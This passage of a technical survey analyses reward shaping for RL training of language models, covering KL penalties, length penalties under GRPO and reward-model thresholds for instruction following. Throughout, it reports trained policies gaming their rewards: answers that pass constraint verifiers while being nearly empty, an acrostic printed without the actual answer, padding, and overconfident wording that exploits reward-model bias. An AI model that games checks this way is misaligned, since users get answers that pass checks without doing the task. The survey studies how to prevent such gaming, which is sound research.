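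$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)+\varepsilon}}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The square root is essentially the standard deviation of the rewards, which is at most 0.5. Dividing by it therefore at least doubles the reward relative to the penalty, if $\varepsilon$ is negligible. In the worked example, where $p=0.2$ and $\beta=0.5$, the multiplier rises from $e^2$ to $e^5$. After one round, 97% of answers would be valid instead of 65%, and mean quality would be about 3.05 instead of 3.7. Valid answers would still keep their relative frequencies.

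The KL penalty is effectively weakest when passes are very rare or very common. At a pass rate of 1%, normalisation makes the reward about ten times as large relative to the penalty. This may contribute to the large quality losses on difficult word-level constraints, although nobody has tested this directly.

Another departure comes from how training programs estimate the divergence. Summing over every possible answer is impossible, so they use the tokens in the sampled rollouts. For token $t$, let $\rho_t$ be its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one. Two common estimators are

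$$K1_t=-\log\rho_t,\qquad K3_t=\rho_t-1-\log\rho_t.$$

If a token's probability has doubled, $\rho_t$ is 0.5, so K1 gives 0.69 and K3 gives 0.19. Both are correct on average over the policy's own samples, and K3 usually varies less.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that an estimator with the right average can still give the wrong gradient. A change in the policy affects the divergence by changing both the log ratios of particular tokens and which answers the policy samples. Adding the estimate to the training loss accounts only for the change in the ratios, while subtracting it from the reward accounts only for the change in sampling. With K1, the part due to the ratios averages to zero, so the reward version gives the exact gradient and the loss version gives no penalty on average.

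Shah and colleagues trained two models on mathematics with each combination:

| Estimator and position | Gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Exact | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable in some runs |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss, as in GRPO | Biased | Stable |

GRPO usually puts K3 in the loss, which gives the gradient of a different penalty, a forward KL divergence at each token that averages over the reference policy's choices instead of the current policy's. Putting K1 in the reward, which gives the exact gradient, worked better. With it, Qwen2.5-7B at $\beta=0.05$ scored 6.21% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19.06% higher on science questions outside the training subject. These tests have known answers, so they don't show whether the exact gradient would also protect the quality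 of explanations.

The choice of estimator probably can't explain the sweep by itself. If answers in the worked example are one token long and rewards are raw, the optimum under the forward KL gives 65.3% valid answers at $\beta=0.5$, compared with 64.9% under the intended penalty. At $\beta=0.05$ it still gives about 96%. But for longer answers, a penalty applied separately at each token no longer guarantees that valid answers keep their relative frequencies.

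The K3 version also pulls only weakly on tokens that have become too likely. Its gradient with respect to a token's log probability is $1-\rho_t$, so once multiplied by $\beta$, the pull on such a token never exceeds $\beta$. An advantage is often close to 1 in size, so at $\beta=0.001$ the reward can push a token up about a thousand times as hard as the penalty pulls it back.

The finite length of training probably matters most. When every valid answer earns the same reward, only the penalty can restore the original mix of valid answers, and a small $\beta$ restores it slowly. Training can therefore end after the policy has learned a shortcut but long before the penalty has undone it. A larger $\beta$ would restore the mix faster, but it strengthens the penalty on every rollout, including those in groups where equal rewards make every advantage zero. That could explain why $\beta=0.05$ prevented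 most of the learning even though the optimum at that value permits almost perfect constraint satisfaction. This explanation is inferred from the equations, and testing it would require much longer runs at several values of $\beta$, with separate quality scores for the valid answers.

### When the reward is wrong

In RLHF, the penalty mainly serves to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied when it can do this. They write the measured reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the error. Whether the penalty can limit the damage depends on how often the reference policy produces answers with extremely large errors.

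Suppose the starting model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving an answer whose reward is too high by 1,000. If training raises that chance to one in a thousand, the average reward rises by about 1, but the KL divergence rises by only about 0.006. If the starting probability were $e^{-1000}$ instead, the same increase in reward would raise the divergence by about 0.99.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. The one-in-a-million case fits this definition if its pattern continues to ever larger errors. Kwa and colleagues proved that, with heavy-tailed errors, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, while being no more useful than it. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it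 becomes a target. If the error and the true value are instead independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's true value grow without limit.

Their tests of two open reward models mostly suggested light tails. For one model, they searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that output the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. But the KL penalty's guarantee assumes that reward errors are independent of true value, and they doubt that real errors are. They cite earlier work on reward-model over-optimisation, which found that true performance began to fall once the policy had moved far enough from the reference.

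A verifier's reward cannot exceed 1, so catastrophic Goodhart cannot occur with a verifier alone. Adding a raw reward-model score could make it possible again. Even when the reward is bounded, the verifier's errors can still be harmful. In the worked example, the verifier accepts the worse answers and rejects the better ones, so its errors are closely tied to quality.

In Rad and colleagues' model, the KL-regularised policy settles with fewer bad answers than the reference policy if the verifier accepts good answers at a higher rate than bad ones, and with more bad answers, at any finite $\beta$, if the verifier favours bad ones. The KL penalty prevents a complete collapse but cannot reverse the direction of learning. Rad and colleagues advise using it "for stability, not as a substitute for signal quality".

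### Training without the penalty

Guo and colleagues trained with $\beta=0$, and so did Rad and colleagues in their coding experiments, to study the effect of the reward on its own. Shah and colleagues found that lower values of $\beta$ gave higher accuracy in their mathematics experiments with both stable versions of the penalty. Leaving the penalty out also saves computation, because the reference policy no longer has to score every rollout.

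These reasons are stronger for mathematics than for constraints. A verifier that compares a number with the known solution checks whether the model did what was asked, so the designer often wants the policy to move far from the reference policy. A word counter doesn't check this, and without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective favours the reference policy's fuller answers. Guo and colleagues used a judge for this purpose. They report that Lambert and colleagues instead stopped training when general performance began to fall, which limits drift without changing the reward.

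The penalty can still help keep training stable. To save time, large training runs often sample rollouts from an older copy of the policy while updating the current one. Shah and colleagues found that this could make training unstable without a penalty, and that using K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, with $\beta=0.005$, stabilised it. They add that regularly resetting the reference policy can close the performance gap between runs with and without the penalty. For constraint following, however, resetting can preserve a shortcut. If the policy has already learned to write "config", a reset makes that policy the new reference, and the penalty then keeps later training close to it.

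## Length penalties

Unlike the KL penalty, which resists every kind of drift, a length term targets only drift in length. It takes almost no compute, since counting tokens needs no second model. Most length terms address answers that are too long. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou et al., 2026) describes two causes of this excess length. In RLHF, policies exploit reward models that overrate verbose answers. In RLVR on mathematics, policies write ever longer reasoning because it slightly raises the chance of a correct result.

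A token count doesn't measure content, so a 32-word explanation of the sky's colour and 32 words of filler get the same length term. The term can therefore help only if the designer knows roughly how long a good answer is, or if another part of the reward separates good answers from bad ones.

GRPO also changes answer length without any length term. *Cliff* (2026), a paper on giving credit for the correct part of a failed solution, shows that GRPO lengthens answers only when the correct rollouts in a group are longer than the incorrect ones. In the sky example, the valid answers have 32 words and 1 word, and the invalid ones have 55 and 70. Multiplying each length by its advantage of +1 or −1 and summing gives −92, so this group pushes the policy towards shorter answers. *Cliff* concludes that policies can't hack GRPO through length, because GRPO favours longer answers only if they are more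 often correct. With a word counter, though, "correct" means only that the answer passed, so the policy can gain by leaving out the explanation.

### Four kinds of length term

Let $R$ be the task reward, $\ell$ the answer's length in tokens and $\lambda$ the weight of the length term. The simplest design uses the reward $R-\lambda\ell$, which subtracts the same amount for every token, whether the answer is a definition or a proof.

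A second design charges nothing until the answer nears a limit $M$, then raises the penalty over a buffer of $B$ tokens. The total reward is $R+\lambda S$, where

$$S(\ell)=\begin{cases}0, & \ell\le M-B,\\[2pt] -\dfrac{\ell-(M-B)}{B}, & M-B<\ell\le M,\\[2pt] -1, & \ell>M.\end{cases}$$

This form comes from DAPO, a variant of GRPO. *ConRub-Med* (2026), which trains models on open-ended medical questions, sets $M=8{,}192$ and $B=2{,}048$, so the penalty starts after 6,144 tokens. An answer of 7,168 tokens loses half a point.

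A fixed limit ignores the fact that some prompts need longer answers than others. Group-relative terms compare each rollout with the others for the same prompt. The version in Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model, gives a correct rollout

$$S_i=0.5-\frac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}},$$

so the shortest rollout in the group gains 0.5 and the longest loses 0.5. A wrong answer can lose points under this rule but can't gain any. *ERR+* (2026) standardises the lengths and passes them through a tanh function, so that one extremely long rollout doesn't flatten the differences among the rest. Li and colleagues multiply instead of adding. Their method, GR³, uses

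$$R_i\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the group's mean length. An answer with a reward of zero stays at zero however short it is.

The fourth design applies the length term only to correct answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) gives a widely used version by Arora and Zanette:

$$R(y)=\mathbf 1[y\text{ correct}]\left(1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell-\mu_c}{s_c}\right)\right).$$

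Here $\mu_c$ and $s_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' lengths for that prompt, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry loss. At $\alpha=0.2$, a correct answer of average length receives a reward of 0.9, and no correct answer receives less than 0.8.

GRPO's normalisation is a reason to apply length penalties only to correct answers. Suppose a group consists of two wrong answers, of 500 and 501 tokens. Any length penalty on wrong answers gives them advantages of +1 and −1, so GRPO reinforces a wrong answer for being one token shorter. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) recommends correct-only rewards for this reason. The paper overstates the problem in its proof, where the advantage grows without limit as the two lengths converge. The advantage actually stays at 1 because the numerator and the standard deviation shrink together, though this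 still produces a full-sized update from a trivial difference in length.

### When GRPO pushes down a correct answer

Even when the length term applies only to correct answers, a correct answer with a large enough length penalty can still fall below the group mean. This can happen, for example, in a group with three correct rollouts whose length terms are 0, −0.2 and −1.0, and one wrong rollout with a length term of 0.

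| Rollout | Length term | Reward at λ = 0.5 | Advantage | Reward at λ = 0.3 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, shortest | 0 | 1.00 | +1.02 | 1.00 | +0.86 |
| Correct, middle | −0.2 | 0.90 | +0.76 | 0.94 | +0.70 |
| Correct, longest | −1.0 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.00 | −1.52 | 0.00 | −1.66 |

With a length penalty weight of 0.5, the mean reward is 0.6, and GRPO makes the longest correct answer less likely because its reward is below the mean. Lowering the weight to 0.3 raises the mean to 0.66 and keeps that answer's reward just above it.

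Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, derived the largest safe weight. Let $p_{\text{err}}$ be the share of wrong rollouts, and let $r^{\text{len}}$ be the length terms, which are zero for wrong answers and zero or negative for correct ones. The longest correct answer stays at or above the mean if

$$1+\lambda\min(r^{\text{len}})\;\ge\;(1-p_{\text{err}})+\lambda\,\text{mean}(r^{\text{len}}),$$

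which rearranges to

$$\lambda\;\le\;\frac{p_{\text{err}}}{\text{mean}(r^{\text{len}})-\min(r^{\text{len}})}.$$

In the example, the bound is $0.25/(-0.3+1.0)$, or about 0.36. If every rollout is correct, $p_{\text{err}}$ is zero and so is the bound, so any positive weight would put some correct answer below the mean. SmartThinker recomputes the weight for each group and uses the largest value allowed, so it applies no length pressure to prompts that the policy always gets right, even though those prompts probably need long reasoning the least.

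*Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026), a single researcher's report on training two small models, describes what may be this effect in a real run. Correct answers earned 1 if they were no longer than the median correct answer and 0.5 if they were longer. Wrong answers earned 0. Vollmer proved that every longer correct answer gets a negative advantage once more than two thirds of the answers in the group are correct. SmartThinker's bound gives the same threshold for these rewards.

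After 40 training steps, the model scored 43.94% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, with a median response length of 1,122 tokens. By step 78, many groups had passed the threshold, accuracy had fallen to 34.34%, and the median length had fallen to 676 tokens. Vollmer's fix raises any negative advantage of a correct answer to zero. Other models in the project were trained with this clamp, but Vollmer did not rerun the one that had declined, so the diagnosis of its decline is less certain than the proof.

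The clamp also preserves a preference for brevity. When every answer in a group is correct, the shorter half still gets positive advantages. Making those answers more likely makes the longer ones less likely, even though GRPO no longer lowers their probability directly.

### Accuracy and length on problems with known answers

SmartThinker also chooses which answers to shorten. It fits one normal distribution to the lengths of all rollouts, with mean $\mu_1$ and variance $\sigma_1^2$, and another to the correct ones, with $\mu_2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. If the correct answers vary less in length, the chance of being correct peaks at

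$$\ell^{\text{opt}}=\mu_2-\frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2}\,(\mu_1-\mu_2).$$

Only correct answers longer than this get a penalty. *Think Right* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also gives a length reward only to correct answers, and compares each one with answers to problems of similar difficulty. Its method, TRAAC, adds shortened copies of the model's own reasoning to the training group.

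| Method | Evaluation | Accuracy, baseline and method | Tokens, baseline and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartThinker | Three mathematics tests, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 60.7, then 61.9 | 9,980, then 5,169 |
| TRAAC | Four mathematics, science and reasoning tests, Qwen3-4B | 39.8, then 48.2 | 7,600, then 4,800 |
| GR³ | MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems | 87.2, then 88.7 | 5,788, then 2,405 |

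These gains aren't directly comparable because their baselines differ. SmartThinker and TRAAC measure gains against the model before this training, so their results include any improvement from the accuracy reward alone. GR³ uses ordinary GRPO after the same 800 steps as its baseline, which is a better test of the length term. TRAAC's evaluation also cut answers off at about 10,000 tokens. Its baseline averaged 9,200 tokens on one competition test, so part of the gain may come from more answers finishing before the cutoff.

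Cruder length penalties did worse. When Li and colleagues tried Arora and Zanette's correct-only penalty at a weight of 0.2, MATH-500 accuracy fell to 60.5%. Kimi k1.5's version made training collapse. When Hu and colleagues replaced their adaptive weight with a fixed one, the model used fewer tokens (3,644) but was less accurate (57.5%). Singh and colleagues report that simply favouring shorter rollouts sharply reduced both length and accuracy in their first experiments.

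In all these experiments, the verifier limited the damage from the length penalty, because a model that cuts too much of its reasoning starts to get wrong numerical answers and loses the reward. A word counter provides no such protection. Also, most of the tokens saved were reasoning, which the user may never read, whereas a constraint on length or wording applies to the answer itself.

### Constraint following and short answers

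IF-RLVR already tends to shorten answers, so a standard length penalty pushes in the wrong direction.

The sky example shows how strongly SmartThinker's rule can favor short answers, with length counted in words instead of tokens. The four answers average 39.5 words, the two valid ones average 16.5, and the formula puts the optimal length at about 4. "Scattering." gets no penalty and an advantage of +1.63. The 32-word explanation gets the largest penalty the bound allows, which reduces its advantage to exactly zero. The bound keeps GRPO from giving either valid answer a negative advantage, but GRPO now reinforces only "Scattering," which explains almost nothing. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method's effectiveness on some open-ended questions is hard to assess.

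An earlier stage of Vollmer's project comes closest to showing the effect. It rewarded brevity, and about three quarters of its prompts were function calls, instruction constraints and requests for structured data. When the model answered without a reasoning phase, its IFEval score rose from 69.92 to 81.61 while its median answer shrank from 277 tokens to 86. Vollmer reports no quality scores for these answers, so it is unclear whether they were concise or nearly empty. With reasoning, accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, fell from 52.02% to 43.43%. The training prompts included no science, and Vollmer concludes that the model had learned to answer briefly from the formatting tasks and did the same on other questions.

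Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025), in *Gazal-R1*, directly but informally observed a loss of quality when they trained a medical model on multiple-choice questions with a penalty for answers over a length limit. The average answer fell from about 1,428 tokens to 245, then rose to 465, and some of the shorter answers were poorly written or seemed to contain invented content. They called the penalty too blunt and replaced it.

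Some valid but poor answers are too long, such as the one that repeated "interview" in bold to reach 972 words. A length penalty would discourage this padding, but it would also discourage a worked solution of the same length.

### Reward models that prefer long answers

A length penalty makes more sense when it offsets a quality reward's bias towards long answers. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the scores of a standard Bradley–Terry reward model had a correlation of 0.533 with answer length. The paper's training method reduced this only to 0.468. Fuller answers are often better, so neither figure measures bias alone.

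*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) isolated the effect of length by holding correctness fixed. For each school mathematics problem, it used a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or wordy. An older model chose the correct answer much more often when it was wordy. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one.

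Whether a length term should reward or penalize longer answers therefore depends on the reward model. A penalty may cancel an older model's bias towards long answers, but it would add to some newer models' bias towards short answers and to the verifier's similar effect.

A penalty that shortens answers as intended can still cause other harm. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a small Llama model on a newer reward model's score, minus 4 or 8 points for every hundred tokens. Answers became shorter, but they also became more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. The penalty was probably the cause, because confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels in runs without it, and the pattern held across four random seeds. Lamparth and colleagues argue that when a designer removes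 one exploitable feature from a reward, training exploits a related one. Their experiment had no verifier, but a policy trained on a combined reward could also shift to confident wording once it can no longer gain from length.

Removing the length penalty is not always safe either. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) compared three rewards. Under ordinary GRPO, answers shrank almost to nothing. A reward for good reasoning steps, without a length penalty, made answers grow until training became unstable. Adding a length penalty to that reward kept length steady. The penalty worked there because another term already rewarded content.

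### Limits in both directions

A general length penalty conflicts with constraints that set a length. In the flower-shop prompt, the minimum of 972 words is one of four constraints, worth 0.25 if each counts equally. A 100-word answer could solve the problem and meet the other three. Writing the extra 872 words would gain 0.25, so breaking the constraint earns a higher total reward if a flat penalty exceeds about 0.0003 per word. A group-relative penalty is also a problem because it favours the valid answer closest to the minimum, where a small miscount would break the constraint.

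If the prompt gives an exact length, the designer can reward closeness to it. *LARFT* (2026) computes the relative deviation $|L-c|/c$ of the word count $L$ from the target $c$ and converts it into a reward between 0 and 1. This gives partial credit for near misses, but it still only checks a constraint, so a response that just repeats keywords can pass.

For other prompts, a two-sided limit could discourage both one-word answers and padding. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), which trains models to imitate human users, compares each answer with the length of the real user's message. If $r$ is the ratio of the two lengths, the penalty is

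$$\min\!\left\{\lambda_{\text{short}}\max\!\left(\tfrac{r_{\min}-r}{r_{\min}},0\right)+\lambda_{\text{long}}\max\!\left(\tfrac{r-r_{\max}}{r_{\max}},0\right),\;p_{\text{cap}}\right\}.$$

Answers with a ratio between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ lose nothing, and short answers lose more than long ones for the same relative violation.

Constraint prompts have no real user's message to compare with, but the reference policy's answer to the request without the constraint could be used instead. If that answer to the sky prompt has 55 words and the designer allows half to one and a half times that length, the allowed range is 28 to 82 words. The 40-word constraint narrows the range to between 28 and 40 words, which includes the full explanation but excludes "Scattering." as far too short.

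In the original group of four, the penalty would have to exceed two thirds of a point to give "Scattering." a negative advantage. But in a group where all the answers pass, any deduction that applies only to the short ones gives them a negative advantage.

A minimum length also encourages models to pad their answers. Adly and colleagues next tried a reward that gave longer wrong answers more credit, to promote deeper reasoning. The model began repeating phrases, so they had to add a penalty for repeated three-word sequences. Yoon and colleagues saw similar repetition with a simple likelihood bonus. Some answers should also be short. If a user asks only for the best price cut, "19.6 yuan" is enough, but a minimum based on a verbose reference policy would penalise it.

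No study appears to have directly tested any of these length terms in IF-RLVR. A useful test would compare training the same policy with constraint verifiers alone, with an added standard length penalty, and with an added two-sided length limit, where both length terms count only the final answer's tokens. It would then score the quality of the valid answers separately for prompts that set a length and prompts that don't.

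## Reward-model thresholds

A reward model's score, unlike a length term, depends on an answer's content. Pyatkin and colleagues used a reward model to counter the loss of quality under IF-RLVR. They checked only whether the score exceeded a threshold, rather than adding it to the reward.

Let $V$ be an answer's verifier reward, $S$ its reward-model score and $\alpha$ the threshold. The final reward is

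$$F=\begin{cases}V+1, & V>0 \text{ and } S>\alpha,\\ V-0.5, & V>0 \text{ and } S\le\alpha,\\ V, & V\le 0.\end{cases}$$

The reward model was the 8-billion-parameter one released with Tülu 3, and $\alpha$ was 7, roughly the model's mean score over a large set of answers. The score counts only when $V>0$, so an answer that fails every constraint gets no reward for quality. The reward is also capped, so raising a score from 7.1 to 20 does not increase the reward. The cap rules out the catastrophic Goodhart that an unbounded score can cause.

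### How the rule changes the advantages

The earlier sky prompt has one constraint, worth 1 point. Suppose the reward model scores the full explanation above 7 and "Scattering." below 7.

| Rollout | V | Final reward | Advantage | Advantage from the verifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 32-word explanation | 1 | 2 | +1.68 | +1 |
| "Scattering." | 1 | 0.5 | −0.15 | +1 |
| An accurate explanation in 55 words | 0 | 0 | −0.76 | −1 |
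| A rambling answer in 70 words | 0 | 0 | −0.76 | −1 |

GRPO now makes "Scattering." slightly less likely, though it still ranks above the accurate answer that ran over the limit.

The result depends on the full explanation being in the group. If a third invalid answer replaces it, the rewards are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and "Scattering." gets an advantage of +1.73. It would get the same advantage with no deduction, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. Without that division, as in *Olmo 3*, the deduction would halve the advantage from 0.75 to 0.375, but training would still favour "Scattering."

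With a single constraint, the rule therefore changes the normalised advantages only when a group contains valid answers on both sides of the threshold. If all the valid answers are on the same side, GRPO makes the same update as it would with the verifier alone.

One good answer is not always enough. Let $\rho$ be the reward for a poor valid answer divided by the reward for a good one, here $0.5/2=0.25$. In a group of $G$ rollouts with $g$ good valid answers, $t$ poor valid ones and the rest invalid, the poor ones fall below the mean if

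$$\rho<\frac{g}{G-t}.$$

In the table, the right-hand side is 1/3. Pyatkin and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per prompt in this experiment. If a group of eight has one good answer, one poor valid answer and six invalid ones, the right-hand side is 1/7, and the poor answer still gets an advantage of +0.28. If one of the invalid answers were replaced by a second good one, the poor answer's advantage would be negative.

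This suggests that the rule protects quality least on hard constraints, where the policy rarely samples an answer that is both full and valid. Yoon and colleagues found the largest quality losses under IF-RLVR on these same constraints.

The ratio also shows why the rule has both a bonus and a deduction. With the bonus alone, the two valid answers in the table would earn 2 and 1, a ratio of 0.5, and "Scattering." would have an advantage of +0.30. A larger $V$ also raises the ratio. With the 10 points that *Tülu 3* gave for a correct answer, the two rewards are 11 and 9.5, and "Scattering." gets +0.85, not much less than it would get from the verifier alone. Pyatkin and colleagues do not say how many points a constraint was worth in this run, so it is unclear whether their rule discouraged such answers or only reinforced them a little less.

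### Prompts with several constraints

The table compares two versions of the verifier reward for a prompt with five constraints. In the first, each satisfied constraint adds 1, and in the second, $V$ is the fraction satisfied.

| Constraints met | Reward-model score | Final reward, plain sum | Final reward, fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Below threshold | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 1 | Above threshold | 2.0 | 1.2 |
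| 2 | Below threshold | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| 5 | Below threshold | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Above threshold | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Crossing the threshold is worth 1.5 points. Under the plain sum, that is as much as meeting one and a half constraints, so a good answer that meets one constraint beats a poor answer that meets two. Under the fraction, it is more than meeting all five constraints, so a good answer that meets one beats a poor answer that meets all five. The fraction also perversely gives a poor answer that meets one or two constraints a lower reward than an answer that meets none.

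Both problems arise because an answer needs to satisfy only one constraint to pass the gate. *Olmo 3* instead sets $V=1$ only when an answer meets every constraint. This again ranks all fully valid answers above the rest, but the policy no longer gets partial credit for near misses.

### Constraint satisfaction lost and quality recovered

Pyatkin and colleagues report results from one run with the threshold, after 1,100 training steps. The table compares it with the starting model, their run with verifiers alone, and the original Tülu 3 model.

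| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B DPO (start) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| IF-RLVR, verifiers alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| IF-RLVR with the threshold | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |
| Original Tülu 3 recipe | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |

Training with verifiers alone lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12.2 points. Adding the threshold reduced the loss to 1.9 points, or by 84%, but the gains on IFEval and IFBench were 55% and 76% smaller than with verifiers alone. The paper describes the model as slightly worse at following instructions, which understates the difference on IFBench.

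Some of the recovered quality may only reflect a policy that learned less. If training with verifiers alone had moved all three scores in a straight line from the first row to the second, AlpacaEval 2 would have been about 30.6 when IFBench reached 30. That is only 1 point below the score with the threshold, a difference within the typical variation between repeated runs that *Olmo 3* reports. Matching on IFEval instead gives about 28.0, so the threshold looks better by 3.6 points. Real training may not follow a straight line, so an early checkpoint from the verifier-only run would be a much better comparison.

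The main experiments also used 16 rollouts per prompt and took about 2,000 steps, while the threshold run used eight rollouts and an effective batch of 512. The threshold run covered only one reward model and one value of $\alpha$. The original Tülu 3 recipe, which used no threshold, scored close to the threshold run on IFBench and 2.9 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, so the threshold run's clearest advantage over it is 3.7 points on IFEval.

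AlpacaEval 2 has no constrained prompts, so its score doesn't show whether the policy's valid answers to such prompts were any fuller.

### Where to put the threshold

The same reward-model score can mean different things on different prompts, so a threshold of 7 may not set the same standard for all of them. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) explains why. The Bradley–Terry loss compares two answers to the same prompt, so adding any amount $C(x)$ to the scores of all answers to prompt $x$ leaves the loss unchanged. A reward model could score every answer to one prompt between 3 and 5 and every answer to another between 9 and 11, and still rank both sets perfectly.

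If GRPO used the raw scores, subtracting the group mean would cancel this shift. But the threshold comes before the subtraction, so the shift determines which answers get the bonus. No valid answer to the first of those two prompts would get it, and every valid answer to the second would. In both cases, the reward model would not affect the normalised advantages for a single constraint.

It helps to calculate how often a group gives the threshold something to separate. If a share $q$ of the policy's valid answers to a prompt exceeds the threshold, and a group has $k$ valid answers, the chance that they fall on both sides is

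$$1-q^k-(1-q)^k.$$

With four valid answers, the chance that some pass the threshold and others fail is 87.5% at $q=0.5$, 34% at $q=0.1$ and 4% at $q=0.01$. A threshold near the middle of the policy's own scores for a prompt therefore gives the most signal. The average score over all prompts can be far from that middle, especially when a constraint lowers the quality of every possible answer, as in the alphabetical summary.

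Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, used a separate threshold for each prompt. They were training a Russian-language model for a company's internal use, and their first run, which used only verifiers, led to nearly empty answers. In one example, the question was how many people in a sample of 250 Americans would have allergies if one in five Americans does, and a system instruction required an acrostic of "EXAMPLE". The policy printed the seven letters, one per line, and never gave the answer, 50.

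They kept the formula of Pyatkin and colleagues and tried three sources for the threshold: reference answers, the fine-tuned model they were training, and a much larger teacher model, Qwen3-235B. With the teacher, they set each prompt's threshold to the mean reward-model score of eight teacher answers. For about 26,000 training prompts, this means scoring roughly 208,000 answers, but the scoring only has to be done once.

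On a Russian translation of IFEval, an 8-billion-parameter model met 76.5% of individual constraints after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning raised this to 79.1% with thresholds from reference answers, 79.3% with thresholds from the fine-tuned model and 80.2% with thresholds from the teacher. A length penalty gave 79.4%, so the choice among these methods made little difference to constraint satisfaction. Tsymboi and colleagues don't report quality scores for these methods or a result for verifiers alone, so the comparison can't show which threshold best prevented empty answers.

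A 32-billion-parameter model's constraint satisfaction rose from 78.7% to 82.7% after training with the teacher's threshold. In tests of general quality, where an LLM judge compares the model's answers with another model's, its score rose from 92.45 to 94.88 on difficult Russian prompts and fell from 66.00 to 64.34 on prompts from the company's own traffic. Quality clearly did not collapse, but how much the threshold contributed is unknown because there was no verifier-only run at that size.

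A threshold set at a teacher's average score plausibly has an advantage over one set at the starting policy's average. As the policy improves, nearly all of its answers eventually exceed its own earlier average, so that threshold no longer separates them. A higher threshold stays useful for longer but gives a weaker signal early in training. The teacher's average may also include answers that broke the constraint, which are often better because they broke it. Averaging only the teacher's valid answers would give a fairer threshold.

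Another approach is to find the point where the reward model stops being reliable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version from Moskovitz and colleagues. Researchers train a policy on the reward model without a KL penalty and plot its rewards against scores from a more trusted "gold" evaluator. They repeat this several times to estimate the reward beyond which further gains no longer raise the gold score, then use the most cautious estimate as the target for the actual training. This requires several extra training runs and an evaluator better than the reward model. The resulting limit is for average reward, so it can still be wrong for an individual prompt.

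### Smoother alternatives

A threshold gives very different rewards to answers that score just above and just below it. At $\alpha=7$, a valid answer that scores 7.01 receives 1.5 points more than one that scores 6.99, although under the Bradley–Terry formula a rater would prefer the first only 50.5% of the time. Valid answers that score 7.01 and 12 receive the same reward, although under the same formula a rater would prefer the second 99% of the time.

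Reward models are not accurate enough to justify such a sharp distinction. The reward model in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) matched about 70% of the preferences in its test set.

Two published transforms replace the step with a curve. Both first subtract $S_{\text{ref}}$, the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, which removes the arbitrary shift. Wang and colleagues use $\log\sigma(S-S_{\text{ref}})$. Fu and colleagues use $\sigma(S-S_{\text{ref}})$, which they call Preference as Reward (PAR).

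| Score minus reference | Threshold rule (added to V) | PAR | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.5 | 0.02 | −4.02 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.27 | −1.31 |
| +1 | +1 | 0.73 | −0.31 |
| +4 | +1 | 0.98 | −0.02 |

The log-sigmoid follows from the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, which multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by $e^{u/\beta}$ for a reward $u$. Wang and colleagues want that factor to depend on the probability that the answer is good, so they set $u=\log p(\text{good})$. They call an answer good if a rater would prefer it to the reference answer, which has probability $\sigma(S-S_{\text{ref}})$ under the Bradley–Terry model.

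The log-sigmoid reduces the reward for improving answers that are already good. Suppose two answers would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With $\beta=1$, training multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10 if it uses raw scores, but only by 1.01 if it uses the log-sigmoid.

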